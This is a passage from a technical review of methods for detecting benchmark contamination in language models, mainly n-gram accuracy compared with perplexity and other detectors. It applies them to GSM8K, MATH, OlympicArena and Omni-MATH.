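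On GSM8K, training on the full text raised the score on seen items by 33.56 points and the score on unseen items by 80% as much. The model could not have memorised the unseen items in this training, so it must have learned something that GSM8K items share, probably the calculator annotations, the `####` before the answer and the typical phrasing of the solutions. Only 6.66 points of the rise on seen items seem to come from having seen those particular items.

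On MATH the proportions are nearly reversed, with about 14 of the 18 points coming from the particular items. Mistral-7B probably had less to learn about the style of MATH, which resembles a lot of other mathematics written in LaTeX. The two benchmarks are not strictly comparable, though, because the GSM8K training used more passes and twice the maximum learning rate.

A model can reach 43.5% n-gram accuracy on GSM8K items it never trained on, more than double the 13% to 19% of models that appear uncontaminated. Such a score suggests that the model trained on text in GSM8K's style, perhaps only the training split, but doesn't show that it trained on the tested items.

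Training on solutions alone raised n-gram accuracy nearly as much as training on the full text, even though some of the starting points fall inside the problem. Most of the rise probably comes from starting points in the solutions. This helps testers, because developers often fine-tune models on solutions alone.

The train-test gap detects contamination less well. With the seen items as the training split and the unseen items as the test split, full-text training raised the gap from −0.07 to 8.23 percentage points on MATH. On GSM8K, twenty passes of full-text training on 1,000 items raised it only from 4.85 to 8.44, and a tester who saw only the final gap could easily attribute it to chance.

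Xu and colleagues describe this experiment as a simple way to estimate an upper bound, yet their 35.54-point gap for Qwen-7B on GSM8K is about four times as large as Mistral-7B's gap in the experiment. Qwen-7B scored only 22.30% on the test split, so it shows much less of the general rise that narrowed Mistral-7B's gap. One possible reason is that Mistral-7B was tested straight after training only on GSM8K, while a model in pretraining sees benchmark items among much other text. The experiment is closer to a final round of fine-tuning than to pretraining.

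The published results are averages, so they don't show how many individual items the test would classify correctly. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that the five starting points in an item are independent. If we call an item "seen" when it has at least three hits, we would be right for about 57% of GSM8K items and 64% of MATH items after full-text training, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figures would be higher if the model had memorised some items completely, and lower if most hits came from items that are easy to predict anyway.

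### Simulated leaks in multiple-choice benchmarks

Hidayat and colleagues measured how well the test classifies individual items, but on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and HellaSwag. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. For each of four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, they drew 600 questions with above-average perplexity from those the model answered incorrectly, so that the model was unlikely to have seen them before. They trained the model on 300 of these for ten passes and held back the other 300. They used LoRA, which reduces computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

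In their version of the test, the prompt contains the question and any earlier options, and the model must write the next option in full. An option counts as reproduced if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.75, and a question counts as leaked if the model reproduces at least one of its four options. The paper gives this second threshold as T = 0.25. Its pseudocode requires the share of reproduced options to exceed T, which would take two options, but the text makes clear that one is enough.

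They compared this test with other detectors:

- The permutation method checks whether the model gives the original order of the options a higher probability than every other order.
- Permutation-Q is a cheaper version that uses only two options at a time.
- The semi-half method deletes all but the last seven words of the question and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged questions that had leaked) and recall (the share of leaked questions that the detector flagged). Flagging every question would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%, so only scores above that are useful.

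| Benchmark | Model | N-gram, whole option | Permutation | Permutation-Q | Semi-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 88.2 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 55.7 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 56.9 |
| MMLU | Gemma-7B | 82.9 | 85.1 | 83.5 | 68.6 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 50.5 |
| HellaSwag | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99.8 | 81.1 | 94.9 | 60.9 |
| HellaSwag | Qwen2.5-7B | 96.0 | 77.7 | 87.9 | 67.9 |
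| HellaSwag | Gemma-7B | 100.0 | 96.2 | 93.7 | 71.0 |
| HellaSwag | Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 85.4 | 96.8 | 68.7 |

The n-gram test was the best detector for every model on HellaSwag. On MMLU it was close to the permutation methods, but its F1 scores don't reflect its many false alarms. It caught at least 98% of the leaked questions with a precision of only 70% to 80%, which implies that it wrongly flagged between 25% and 41% of the questions the model had not trained on.

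This would be a serious problem on a real benchmark where few questions have leaked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions had leaked and the test had the same error rates as on Qwen2.5-7B. It would flag 98 of the leaked questions but also about 370 of the other 900, so only about one in five flagged questions would be a real leak.

Hidayat and colleagues trace many of the false alarms to options that many questions share. In MMLU's Moral Scenarios section, for example, every question has the same four combinations of "Wrong" and "Not wrong", so a model trained on a few of them can write out the options for all the others. Training probably raised scores on the unseen GSM8K items for the same reason, since they share notation and layout with the seen ones. HellaSwag's options differ from question to question, and the test produced no false alarms there.

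These results apply only partly to long mathematical solutions, where much of the text is predictable. Solving a problem does not reveal the wording of its wrong answer options, so reproducing one in full is much stronger evidence of contamination than matching five tokens in the middle of an equation. However, a solution can be tested at many more points than four short options can.

The simulation was also an easy case because the model made ten passes over just 300 questions. Detection did not get noticeably worse when Hidayat and colleagues mixed other random data into the training, but this setup is still far from one in which a question appears once among billions of tokens. They also chose T using the F1 scores from the same experiments, which may slightly inflate the n-gram results.

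The probe may work for testers who have only an instruction-tuned model. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, it achieved F1 scores of 88.8 on MMLU and 100 on HellaSwag, slightly higher than on the base model. But this version was trained on the leaked questions after instruction tuning, so we can't tell whether instruction tuning would hide earlier memorisation.

### Contamination from ordinary web pages

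A more realistic test needs problems that appeared in a model's pretraining data without anyone planting them there. Mathis (2025) built such a dataset, MathCONTA, for the TU Wien thesis *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*. The dataset has 50 contaminated and 50 clean problems, all with full solutions.

The contaminated problems come from OpenWebMath, a public collection of about 6.3 million mathematical web pages. Mathis copied each problem and solution exactly, including any typos. A problem counted as clean only if an exact search of OpenWebMath did not find it and it came from a printed German textbook, Mathis's own writing or adaptation, or a web page published after 2024. The contaminated and clean sets each contain 12 word problems, 18 problems from the AMC 8 contest, 10 from the AIME and 10 from a mathematics forum.

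The labels apply to models that trained on OpenWebMath, of which Mathis tested DeepSeekMath-7B, Llemma-7B, OLMo-7B and OLMo-2-13B. The labels are less certain for DeepSeekMath-7B, because its developers used OpenWebMath as examples of good mathematical pages when they collected their own. Exact searching can also miss a reworded copy of a problem labelled "clean".

N-gram accuracy was among the detectors in the comparison. Mathis placed 20 random starting points in each problem and solution, tried values of n from 1 to 7, and let the data decide how high a score should count as contaminated. The other detectors were:

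- Min-K%, which averages the probabilities of the least probable tokens in the text. A low average suggests that the text is new to the model.
- Conta Traces, which follows how the log-probability adds up from token to token.
- CDD (contamination detection via output distribution), which samples many answers to the same prompt and checks whether they are nearly identical.
- N-gram log-likelihood, Mathis's variant of n-gram accuracy, which averages the log-probabilities of the original tokens instead of scoring a hit or a miss.
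- N-gram CDD, also Mathis's own, which applies CDD to short continuations from three places in the text.

Mathis chose each detector's settings on 70 problems and tested it on the other 30. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each detector classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | All models together | DeepSeekMath-7B | Llemma-7B | OLMo-7B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
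| Min-K% | 56 | 63 | 63 | 47 | 53 |
| N-gram accuracy | 53 | 43 | 43 | 53 | 50 |
| Conta Traces | 50 | 53 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| N-gram log-likelihood | 49 | 60 | 63 | 50 | 50 |
| CDD | 48 | 43 | 50 | 50 | 43 |
| N-gram CDD | 48 | 53 | 50 | 53 | 50 |

None of these results differs significantly from guessing, and taking a vote across the detectors did not help. In the combined results, the thesis gives the same confidence interval and p-value for n-gram accuracy as for CDD, although the two accuracies differ. This is probably a copying error, and it doesn't affect the conclusion, since an accuracy of 53% on 120 predictions is well within the range of chance.

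The test is too small to rule out a weak signal. On 30 problems, guessing will often score anywhere between 33% and 67%. Combining the models gives 120 predictions, but they concern the same 30 problems. A detector that was right 60% of the time could easily fail to reach significance. Our rough estimates for Mistral-7B, after many passes over the items, were 57% and 64%. The result does rule out a detector that works reliably on problems like these.

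Mathis also compared raw scores, without a paraphrased reference set, so a clean but predictable solution could easily score higher than a contaminated one with unusual wording.

The contaminated and clean sets could also differ in style, because a non-native English speaker wrote all the clean word problems. Such differences usually make a detector look better than it is, but the detectors here still stayed near 50%.

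The detectors probably failed because the models had seen the problems too rarely to memorise them. Mathis suggests that this contamination is subtle and incidental, whereas earlier studies mostly added it by fine-tuning. Braun describes similar results for probability-based detectors on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. In a comparison of text from the Pile's training and test portions, the detectors performed barely above chance, probably because the models had seen most of the training text only about once and because many documents have near-copies in both portions.

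Even access to a model's internal activations may not help much. Braun cites a detector designed to detect familiarity from these activations. On models whose training data included known test items once or twice, it scored 54.0 and 51.9, where 50 is chance.

When n-gram accuracy fails to detect a solution that was in the training data, it may still have measured memorisation correctly. A model that read the solution once and can't reproduce it should score low. The solution is still contaminated, so a low score can't show that a benchmark is clean.

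No one has added a known number of copies of each solution to a pretraining corpus and then measured n-gram accuracy for every item. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* trained models that would suit this experiment, but used them to study how contamination affects benchmark scores.

### Perplexity and other detectors

Perplexity is the most obvious alternative because it measures the same predictions on a continuous scale. If training raises the probability of each correct token from 0.6 to 0.9, n-gram accuracy stays the same because those tokens already ranked first, but perplexity falls from 1.67 to 1.11. If a correct token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while a different token has 0.4, greedy decoding still picks the other token. Perplexity can therefore detect exposure before the model can reproduce the text.

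The Mistral-7B experiment included both measures. These are the perplexities of the solutions before and after training on the full text:

| Benchmark | Seen, before | Seen, after | Unseen, before | Unseen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.25 | 1.34 | 3.20 | 1.58 |
| MATH | 2.41 | 1.56 | 2.49 | 2.30 |

Testers can't avoid the problem of shared notation by switching to perplexity, because perplexity also responds to style. On GSM8K, log perplexity fell 80% as much for unseen items as for seen ones, the same proportion as for n-gram accuracy. On MATH, the proportions were 18% for perplexity and 22% for n-gram accuracy.

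Perplexity showed a clearer gap between seen and unseen items than n-gram accuracy did. After full-text training, the perplexity gap was 15.34 percentage points on GSM8K and 20.04 on MATH, about twice the gaps for n-gram accuracy. After training on solutions only, the gaps were 19.34 and 23.25 for perplexity, compared with 8.75 and 10.07 for n-gram accuracy. The two measures have different scales, so a gap twice as large isn't necessarily twice as informative. But before training, the GSM8K gap was −0.94 for perplexity and 4.85 for n-gram accuracy, so the change after training is easier to see with perplexity.

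Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, gives error rates on mathematics for perplexity but not for n-gram accuracy. Sela fine-tuned small Pythia models for three passes on 300 ordinary training items plus 1, 5 or 10 copies of each of 100 others, then tested how well the detectors distinguished these 100 contaminated items from 100 that the model had not seen.

The closest relative of n-gram accuracy in the comparison is CDD, which also needs only the model's output. The table shows the percentage of items that CDD and perplexity classified correctly for the largest model, with 410 million parameters:

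| Share of parameters trained | Copies | GSM8K, CDD | GSM8K, perplexity | MATH, CDD | MATH, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 | 50 | 58 | 50 | 58 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 51 | 78 | 50 | 73 |
| 5.9% | 1 | 50 | 75 | 51 | 64 |
| 5.9% | 10 | 92 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| 100% | 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 77 |
| 100% | 10 | 96 | 100 | 51 | 98 |

With one copy, CDD did no better than guessing in any of these conditions, while perplexity always did at least somewhat better. CDD worked only after the model had learned to produce nearly the same answer every time. Sela chose the cut-offs using the same items the detectors had to classify, so all the accuracies are somewhat inflated.

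We expect n-gram accuracy to be less sensitive than perplexity but more sensitive than CDD. It requires only five or ten correct tokens at a time, and the model is given the original text again at every starting point. CDD gives the model only the problem and compares answers of up to 100 tokens, so an early change of wording can make the rest of the answer diverge. But nobody has compared all three on the same long solutions with enough items to confirm this order.

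Min-K% did about as well as perplexity in this experiment. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, detectors of this kind are good at finding exact copies but do worse when the training data contains a paraphrase. N-gram accuracy has the same weakness.

Contamination is harder to detect in large models that reason at length before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares detectors on deliberately contaminated models and reports the chance that a contaminated item gets a more suspicious score than a clean one. In one setting, the averages over six benchmarks, most of them mathematical, were 54.0% for completing the problem text word for word, 53.3% for CDD and 55.2% for a refined version of Min-K%. The first is the completion test of Wu and colleagues, which does not test recall of the solution, so it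 could miss a model trained only on the answers.

LiRA was the best detector in that setting, scoring 88.1. It compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, which corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict.

Another method, CoDeC, gives the model some examples first and counts an item as suspicious if they lower the item's probability. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses it to check its benchmarks. The examples should help a model that doesn't know the benchmark's format, but a model that had learned GSM8K's notation from other items would gain little from them. CoDeC may therefore also mistake familiarity with the style for familiarity with the item.

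The detectors also differ in what they need and how much work they take:

| Detector | What the tester needs | Work for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or Min-K% | Token probabilities | One pass over the text |
| LiRA | Token probabilities from two models | One pass with each model |
| Permutation-Q, four options | Token probabilities | 12 short passes |
| N-gram accuracy, n = 5 and K = 5 | Output only | 5 generations, 25 tokens in total |
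| CDD, as Sela ran it | Output only | 51 generations of up to 100 tokens each |

N-gram accuracy takes no more compute than perplexity if the tester can see how the model ranks possible next tokens, and it is still practical if the tester can't. A full check of GSM8K using Xu and colleagues' method covers 4,319 items, each in four versions. Perplexity requires 17,276 passes, while n-gram accuracy without the rankings requires 86,380 short generations.

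A tester who can get token probabilities should therefore compute both measures, because perplexity is more sensitive and n-gram accuracy shows which passages the model can reproduce. Xu and colleagues warn that the provider of a closed model could use submitted benchmark data for training. The later prompts in an n-gram accuracy test contain most of the published solution, so the test itself could contaminate the next version of the model.

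## What has the probe found in GSM8K, MATH and olympiad benchmarks?

N-gram accuracy has produced good evidence that several model families from 2023 and early 2024 were trained on GSM8K and MATH, and that some were trained on MATH's test split. It flagged less than 1% of the problems in two olympiad benchmarks, but the benchmarks' creators ran the test in a way that could have missed most contamination.

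### The 2024 survey of 31 models

Xu and colleagues measured 5-gram accuracy, 10-gram accuracy and perplexity for 31 models, using up to 3,000 items from each split. They list GPT-4 and Claude 3 among the models they evaluated, but their result tables cover only models with downloadable weights. They downloaded those models between August 2023 and April 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them all.

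The table shows the train-test gap, in percentage points, for 13 of the models. The perplexity gaps use the percentage rise from the original to the paraphrased text instead of the relative drop. The original perplexity can be close to 1, so these gaps can be very large, and they are not on the same scale as the n-gram gaps.

| Model | GSM8K, 5-gram | GSM8K, perplexity | MATH, 5-gram | MATH, perplexity |
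|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 35.5 | 25.8 | 4.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 35.2 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 20.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 30.1 | 64.8 | 17.7 | 45.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 29.1 | 67.8 | 20.5 | 72.4 |
| Aquila2-7B | 23.2 | 75.3 | 15.2 | 158.8 |
| Aquila2-34B | 23.1 | 39.8 | 18.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 22.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 17.9 | 11.8 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 13.7 | 28.8 | 1.6 | −0.9 |
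| Yi-34B | 11.6 | 10.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Phi-2 | 10.6 | −2.0 | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 3.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The seven models with the largest 5-gram gaps on GSM8K all come from the Qwen, InternLM2 and Aquila2 families, and the same seven have the largest gaps at n = 10. The Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Grok models all have 5-gram gaps between −2.1 and 3.8 points.

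Deliberately training Mistral-7B produced a gap of 8.44 points on GSM8K, which serves as a rough yardstick. Thirteen of the 31 models exceed it, though Phi-2 probably doesn't belong with them, because its gap comes from small differences and there is no sign of it in perplexity. On MATH, deliberate training produced a gap of 8.23 points, and only the two InternLM2 models, the two Aquila2 models and Qwen-1.8B exceed it.

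There is outside support for two of the three families. Aquila2's documentation discloses accidental training on GSM8K data. The developers of InternLM2 trained some versions further on science and mathematics data, and Xu and colleagues suspect from the technical report that this data included the GSM8K training split. The versions labelled "Base" did not get this extra training, so we can compare models before and after it. The 5-gram accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent, were:

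| Model | Training split, original | Training split, paraphrased | Test split, original | Test split, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Base | 11.97 | 12.16 | 12.33 | 12.13 |
| InternLM2-7B | 34.76 | 17.73 | 20.24 | 16.42 |

Before the extra training, the model did about equally well on all four texts. Afterwards, its accuracy on the original training split nearly tripled, while the other three scores rose by 4 to 8 points. The 20-billion-parameter version shows the same pattern. This evidence is among the most convincing in the survey because differences in tokenizer or general ability between unrelated models can't explain it.

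### Models with a small gap but large drops

A small train-test gap can also mean that a model is familiar with both splits. On GSM8K, three models have gaps of less than 7 points but lose more than 20% of their accuracy on each split when the text is reworded:

| Model | Relative drop, training split | Relative drop, test split | Test drop as a share of training drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 22.7% | 21.2% | 93% |
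| Aquila-7B | 23.7% | 21.1% | 89% |
| Orca-2-7B | 29.8% | 23.3% | 78% |

Training on one split also causes some drop on the other. In the Mistral-7B experiment on GSM8K, the drop on unseen items was 51% to 59% of the drop on seen ones. The ratio for the three models here is well above that range, which suggests similar exposure to both splits. They could also have learned GSM8K's style from datasets that imitate it. A general preference for that style over GPT-3.5's would lower both scores equally.

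A lower share doesn't clear a model, however. For Aquila2-34B, which had accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, it is 57%.

The evidence of exposure to a test split is strongest for the Qwen models on MATH. Rewording the test split lowers the 5-gram accuracy of Qwen-1.8B by 19%, Qwen-7B by 29% and Qwen-14B by 31%. When Mistral-7B was deliberately trained on other MATH items, rewording lowered its accuracy on unseen items by only 8% to 11%, so it is hard to attribute the Qwen results to the training split alone. Rewording the test split also raises Qwen-14B's perplexity by 70%, compared with 13% for Mistral-7B.

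We can't tell from these results whether Alibaba used the benchmark file or collected the same solutions from a contest website. To settle such questions, Xu and colleagues ask developers to publish a "Benchmark Transparency Card" with each model. The card would state which splits the developer trained on, whether anyone reworded or reformatted them, and whether the developer used the benchmark to choose training settings.

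### How far perplexity agreed

The two measures rank the models similarly on GSM8K. The rank correlation between their train-test gaps is 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Most of the disagreement comes from Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, which rank 15th and 12th by n-gram accuracy but last by perplexity. Without them, the correlation is 0.89.

This agreement is reassuring, but the two measures are not independent. Both use the same model's predictions on the same texts and paraphrases. If GPT-3.5 had reworded one split more heavily than the other, both gaps would be wrong in the same direction.

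N-gram accuracy and perplexity sometimes disagree. On MATH, the 5-gram accuracy gaps between the training and test splits for Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B are no larger than those of models that appear clean, but their perplexity gaps of 17.6 and 20.3 points stand out. A likely reason is that Qwen-14B ranks most of the correct tokens first on both splits, so its n-gram accuracy can't be much higher on the training split. Perplexity still reflects the model's greater certainty on the training split (1.26, compared with 1.44 on the test split).

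ChatGLM2-6B has a much larger gap by perplexity than by n-gram accuracy on GSM8K. Near the end of a solution, it often writes "Answer:" and a box where the original has `####`. Xu and colleagues suggest that it trained on a reformatted copy.

### How many individual problems did the models reproduce?

Xu and colleagues also published how many problems had each number of hits, from zero to five, for 14 of the models. The table shows the number of flagged problems (those with all five hits) for the eight models that had more than one flagged problem in any split. Each split has 3,000 problems except the GSM8K test split, which has 1,319.

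| Model | GSM8K training | GSM8K test | MATH training | MATH test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 223 | 0 | 67 | 25 |
| Qwen-7B | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Qwen-14B | 6 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0 | 0 | 39 | 4 |
| Aquila2-7B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0 | 0 | 26 | 7 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Qwen-1.8B reproduced all five 5-grams in 7.4% of the GSM8K training items, 2.2% of the MATH training items and 0.8% (25) of the MATH test items. The other six models did so on no more than one problem each, so luck is unlikely to explain the 25 MATH test items. Some of them may be near-duplicates of training problems, though.

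The zeros on the GSM8K test split don't show that the split is clean, because one of them belongs to Aquila2-34B. On the MATH test split, Qwen-14B has a higher 5-gram accuracy than Qwen-1.8B (61% compared with 40%) but only a third as many flagged problems.

### The missing fifth match

The full distribution shows where Qwen-14B's problems went. These are the numbers of MATH test problems with each number of hits, with two models added whose accuracy on this split falls by less than 5% after rewording:

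| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 39 | 272 | 519 | 843 | 1,319 | 8 |
| Qwen-7B | 118 | 444 | 733 | 874 | 827 | 4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 277 | 816 | 938 | 616 | 328 | 25 |
| Yi-34B | 248 | 906 | 1,077 | 604 | 165 | 0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 366 | 988 | 976 | 547 | 123 | 0 |

Qwen-14B matched four of the five n-grams in 1,319 problems and all five in only 8. (The GSM8K test split also has 1,319 problems, but this seems to be a coincidence, since the row adds up to 3,000.) A model that can reproduce a solution at four places should usually manage the fifth, so one of the five starting points is probably almost impossible to match.

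We can test this. Suppose the opposite, that all five starting points in a problem are equally hard. Each problem then has some probability p of a hit at any one point. This probability can differ from problem to problem, but the five hits are independent once we know p. The expected share of problems with k hits is

$$\frac{N_k}{N}=\binom{5}{k}\,E\!\left[p^k(1-p)^{5-k}\right]$$

where N is the number of problems, N_k is the number with k hits and E is the average over problems. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that E[p⁵] · E[p³(1−p)²] can't be smaller than (E[p⁴(1−p)])². In terms of the counts, this means

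$$N_5\;\ge\;\frac{(N_4/5)^2}{N_3/10}$$

For Qwen-14B, the right-hand side is (1,319/5)² / (843/10) ≈ 825. If the starting points were equally hard, at least about 825 problems should have five hits, whatever the mix of memorised and unseen problems. The actual number is 8, a difference too large to be chance. For Qwen-7B, the minimum is 313 and the actual number is 4. The starting points therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

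If one starting point is almost impossible to match, the rest of Qwen-14B's row makes sense. Almost all of its hits come from the other four points, where its accuracy is about 76%, and in the 1,319 problems with four hits, it matched at every point where it realistically could.

The hard starting point is probably the first, where the prompt may be only two tokens long, which is rarely enough to identify a problem. The other candidate is the last, but two remarks in the paper suggest that a model can match the text there. Xu and colleagues quote one GSM8K target that consists of a line break, the `####` marker and the final answer, 12. They also say that Aquila2-34B consistently failed where the original has `####`. The last starting point therefore seems to come about five tokens before the end, which leaves a full 5-gram to predict.

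The looser scores support this explanation. The number of problems with five hits rises only from 8 to 17 with edit distance and to 48 with ROUGE-L, while 1,375 and 1,531 problems, respectively, still stop at four. If Qwen-14B were missing the fifth match because of a space or a slightly different command, these scores should recover many of those problems. The model's output at the hard point must usually be quite different from the original, as we would expect if it had started to write another problem.

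Among problems where Qwen-1.8B matched at least four n-grams, it matched all five in 7% of cases on the MATH test split and 21% on the GSM8K training split. The corresponding figures for Qwen-14B were 0.6% and 4%. GSM8K items often begin with an unusual name, which may help a model recognise them, but this doesn't explain why the smaller model had higher rates. The reason is unknown, but Alibaba may have trained Qwen-1.8B on benchmark items more often or in a different layout.

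### What this does to "all five" as a criterion

The number of flagged problems depends mostly on how often a model gets past the hard starting point, so it greatly understates how much the model can reproduce. It can also rank models in the wrong order. Qwen-1.8B has three times as many flagged problems in the MATH test split as Qwen-14B, but only 353 problems with at least four hits, compared with 1,327 for Qwen-14B.

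The paper argues that flagged problems can reveal contamination when both splits have leaked and the train-test gap is near zero. Qwen-14B's MATH results are an example, though the contamination is barely visible in the strict count of 8 and clearer in the full distribution.

However, lowering the requirement to four hits would not be safe without a baseline. Yi-34B and Baichuan2-13B show little sign of having memorised the MATH test split, yet they reach four hits on 165 and 123 problems, or 4% to 6% of the sample. Qwen-14B may predict mathematics better and so have more chance matches, but probably not eight times as many. Its count is therefore good evidence about the split as a whole, but for any single problem with four hits, we would still want to check which n-grams the model matched.

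GSM8K seems to have more than one hard point. InternLM2-20B has exactly two hits on 1,830 of the 3,000 training items, three on 308 and four on one. If all points were equally hard, the inequality for the next step down would require at least about 2,060 items with three hits. A model that learned the solutions but not the questions, or learned a different way of writing the answer, would show this pattern.

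A tester can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the hit rate at each starting point along with the total. If a starting point has a hit rate near zero for every model, it should not count towards the criterion. Xu and colleagues published the counts for each problem but not for each starting point, so we have to infer the hard one from the totals.

### OlympicArena

*OlympicArena* contains 11,163 problems from 62 competitions in seven subjects, including 3,233 in mathematics. Its makers downloaded the contest papers as PDFs, converted them to text and tested for contamination with 5-grams. For the 3,259 problems without a published solution, they combined the problem with only its answer, so a flag on one of these is weak evidence that the model knows a solution.

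They flagged a problem if every prediction was correct, but their definition of "correct" was loose. An n-gram counted if either its edit-distance similarity or its ROUGE-L score was above 75%. This would accept some n-grams with a wrong number or a changed word. The results were:

| Model | Type | Flagged, mathematics | Flagged, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B | Base | 24 | 43 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | Chat | 19 | 30 |
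| InternLM2-20B | Base | 14 | 19 |
| InternLM2-20B-Chat | Chat | 17 | 19 |
| Yi-34B | Base | 10 | 12 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | Chat | 2 | 2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Yi-34B | Chat, built on Yi-34B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-7B | Base | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0 | 0 |

The base version of Qwen1.5-32B had the most flagged problems, at 43, or 0.4% of the benchmark. Of these, 24 were in mathematics, or 0.7% of the mathematics problems, and the corresponding chat model solved three of the 24.

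The number solved across all subjects is less certain. The paper gives a total of 14, but the published subject rows add up to 5, and the entry for computer science is missing. To reach 14, the model would have had to solve all nine flagged programming problems. Its overall programming score corresponds to about six correct programs in 1,170 attempts (five at each of 234 problems), so the true total is probably between 5 and 11.

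The base version of Yi-34B has 12 flagged problems, its developers' chat version has 2, and a version tuned by another group has none. Tuning probably changed how the model continues a half-finished solution rather than erasing the text from its memory, and *OlympicArena* suggests a similar explanation. InternLM2-20B's total stayed the same after tuning, so the effect varies. GPT-4o has no flagged problems, but it is a chat model with no public base version for comparison, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI's training data contained none of the problems.

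Some of the flagged problems may also be false alarms. The paper's example is a physics problem about the fractional quantum Hall effect. The text the model had to supply includes the rest of the abbreviation "FQHE", the phrase "fractionally charged quasiparticles", and the powers of ten in the mass and charge of an electron, 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻¹⁹. A model trained on other physics text could predict all of these without having seen the problem.

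### Omni-MATH

In *OMNI-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,428 olympiad-level problems with solutions, 3,242 from the contests' own pages, 888 from the AoPS forum and 298 from the AoPS wiki. They tested 5-grams at K random positions in each problem and solution, but don't give the value of K. They also don't say explicitly that every 5-gram has to match, although this is the most natural reading.

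The table gives their results, with the percentages converted into numbers of problems:

| Model | Flagged | Flagged and solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 0.70% (31) | 0.27% (12) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.63% (28) | 0.16% (7) |
| NuminaMath-72B-CoT | 0.56% (25) | 0.34% (15) |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, second entry | 0.47% (21) | 0.16% (7) |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, first entry | 0.41% (18) | 0.09% (4) |
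| Mathstral-7B | 0.29% (13) | 0.07% (3) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.27% (12) | 0.07% (3) |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 0.23% (10) | 0.02% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.09% (4) | 0.07% (3) |
| GPT-4o | 0.04% (2) | 0.04% (2) |

Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct appears twice. One of the entries is probably the 72-billion-parameter version, which is in the paper's main results but otherwise missing here.

Gao and colleagues conclude that leakage has little impact on their findings, which would be right if the list of flagged problems were complete. Even if Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct had solved all 12 of its flagged problems purely from memory, removing those correct answers would lower its score only from 36.20% to 35.93%, which wouldn't change its rank among the models they tested.

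### Was the contamination negligible?

The calculation above holds only if the test finds most of the contaminated problems, which is doubtful. None of the ten models in the Omni-MATH check is a base model, and the Yi-34B results suggest that tuning can hide most of the matches. The conclusion that leakage had little effect also doesn't cover the two models with the highest scores on the benchmark, OpenAI's o1-mini (60.54%) and o1-preview (52.55%), because they weren't included in the check.

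The flagged problems are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If K = 5 and the five hits are independent, a model that matches 37% of 5-grams on text it has never seen will match all five in 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%, of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct was flagged at this rate. Models that appear clean matched 24% to 34% of 5-grams on the MATH test split, and a specialised mathematics model could easily do better, so all 31 of the problems flagged for Qwen could have been matched by chance.

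At the same time, the test could miss many problems that the model did see. After eight passes over MATH items, Mistral-7B matched 51.28% of 5-grams on those items and 35.66% on unseen ones. With five independent hits, this would flag 3.5% of the seen problems and 0.6% of the unseen ones. If the same rates applied to Omni-MATH, we would expect the following:

| Share of Omni-MATH that the model had seen | Expected number of flagged problems |
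|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| 5% | 32 |
| 10% | 39 |
| All | 157 |

Random variation alone would move these numbers by five or six, so the observed 31 fits the first three rows about equally well. The result is compatible both with no contamination and with more than 400 contaminated problems. The true rates for Omni-MATH could be quite different, because K is unknown and olympiad solutions are longer and less formulaic than those in MATH. A model that had memorised some problems completely would also have more flags than calculated here.

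The two olympiad checks support the narrower claim that these models can't reproduce a large share of the problems word for word as they appear in the benchmarks. If Qwen1.5-32B had completely memorised a tenth of *OlympicArena*'s mathematics problems, we would expect around 300 flags instead of 24, unless a starting point that was almost impossible to predict from suppressed them. A model could still have trained on a differently worded copy of a solution, or have seen the exact text too few times to memorise it.

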